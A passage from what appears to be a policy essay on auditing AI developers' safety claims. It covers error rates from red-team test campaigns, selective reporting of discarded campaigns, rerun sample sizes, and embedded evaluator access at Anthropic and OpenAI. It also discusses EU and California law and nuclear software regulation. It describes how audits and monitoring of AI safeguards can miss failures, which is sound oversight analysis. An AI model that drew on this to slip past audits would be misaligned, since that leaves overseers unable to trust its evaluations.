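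A wrong assumption damages both figures equally. Auditors can estimate the grader's miss rate with known failures and can search the list of attacks for rewordings, but they cannot check the last row as directly. Gelman and colleagues say that a valid data model is just as critical as a justified prior, and for AI the data model probably deserves more of the auditor's time. Harrell's experience suggests that it may not get that time. In his comments on the guidance, he says that FDA reviewers know priors well but accept too many conventional methods without question, such as models whose assumptions no one has tested.

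Rerunning the tests addresses selective reporting more directly than inspecting the log. If an auditor runs 2,995 new tests once and accepts the result, a borderline system has a 5% chance of passing, no matter how many test campaigns the developer discarded beforehand. A Bayesian can also use the auditor's results without working out how the developer chose what to submit. This works only if the developer can't keep resubmitting until it passes, and the auditor has attacks that the developer hasn't seen and trained against.

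A smaller rerun reliably detects only high failure rates. With 300 new tests, an auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a system that fails 1 time in 100, but only a 45% chance if it fails 1 time in 500. A borderline system that fails 1 time in 1,000 would show no failures, and so pass, 74% of the time.

The auditor also has to know that the tested system is the one customers get. An auditor with access to the developer's servers can use a hash to check that the model's weights match, but the safeguards also include filters, instructions and settings, which can change separately. An outsider who can only send requests to the model has to take the developer's word for it.

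### Access, law and nuclear practice

Two AI companies now let some outsiders see more than that. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators get less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

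An assessor with access like an employee's has a realistic chance of discovering unreported campaigns, because employees talk about them and internal systems record them. An audit limited to an agreed scope could miss them. If a company redacted the number of discarded campaigns as confidential, readers of the report could no longer interpret the error rate. Access also doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, so an assessor who finds nine discarded campaigns still needs a rule for what follows from them.

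Neither of the main legal frameworks requires a developer to state an error rate or a credence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks signatories to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks in numbers or in words, so a developer can comply by rating a risk as "unlikely". California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It defines such risks partly by their size, such as more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but sets no maximum probability.

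SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer publishes a 5% error rate from the best of ten campaigns, a regulator can use the logs to refute the claim. An inflated credence would be harder to challenge, because the developer could say it sincerely believed its prior, and a court would have to decide whether that belief was reasonable. A dated record of the prior's sources would make that easier to judge.

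Nuclear regulators have dealt with statistical claims about software for much longer, and they rarely accept a test result as sufficient evidence on its own. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation looks for both evidence that the developers of safety-critical software built it well and independent checks on the finished product, which can include statistical testing. In the 2011 revision of its Regulatory Guide 1.152, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to endorse numerical reliability goals as the sole means of showing that a digital safety system is reliable. In a common position, several nuclear regulators, mostly European, urge extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

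Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes 46,050 demands without a failure, which is feasible in simulation. Reactor engineers can also use the physics of the plant to work out which emergencies the software will face and roughly how often, but red teams have no such model of attackers. An AI regulator who followed the British approach would require a run of independent tests without a failure and separate evidence about how the developer trained the model and built its safeguards.
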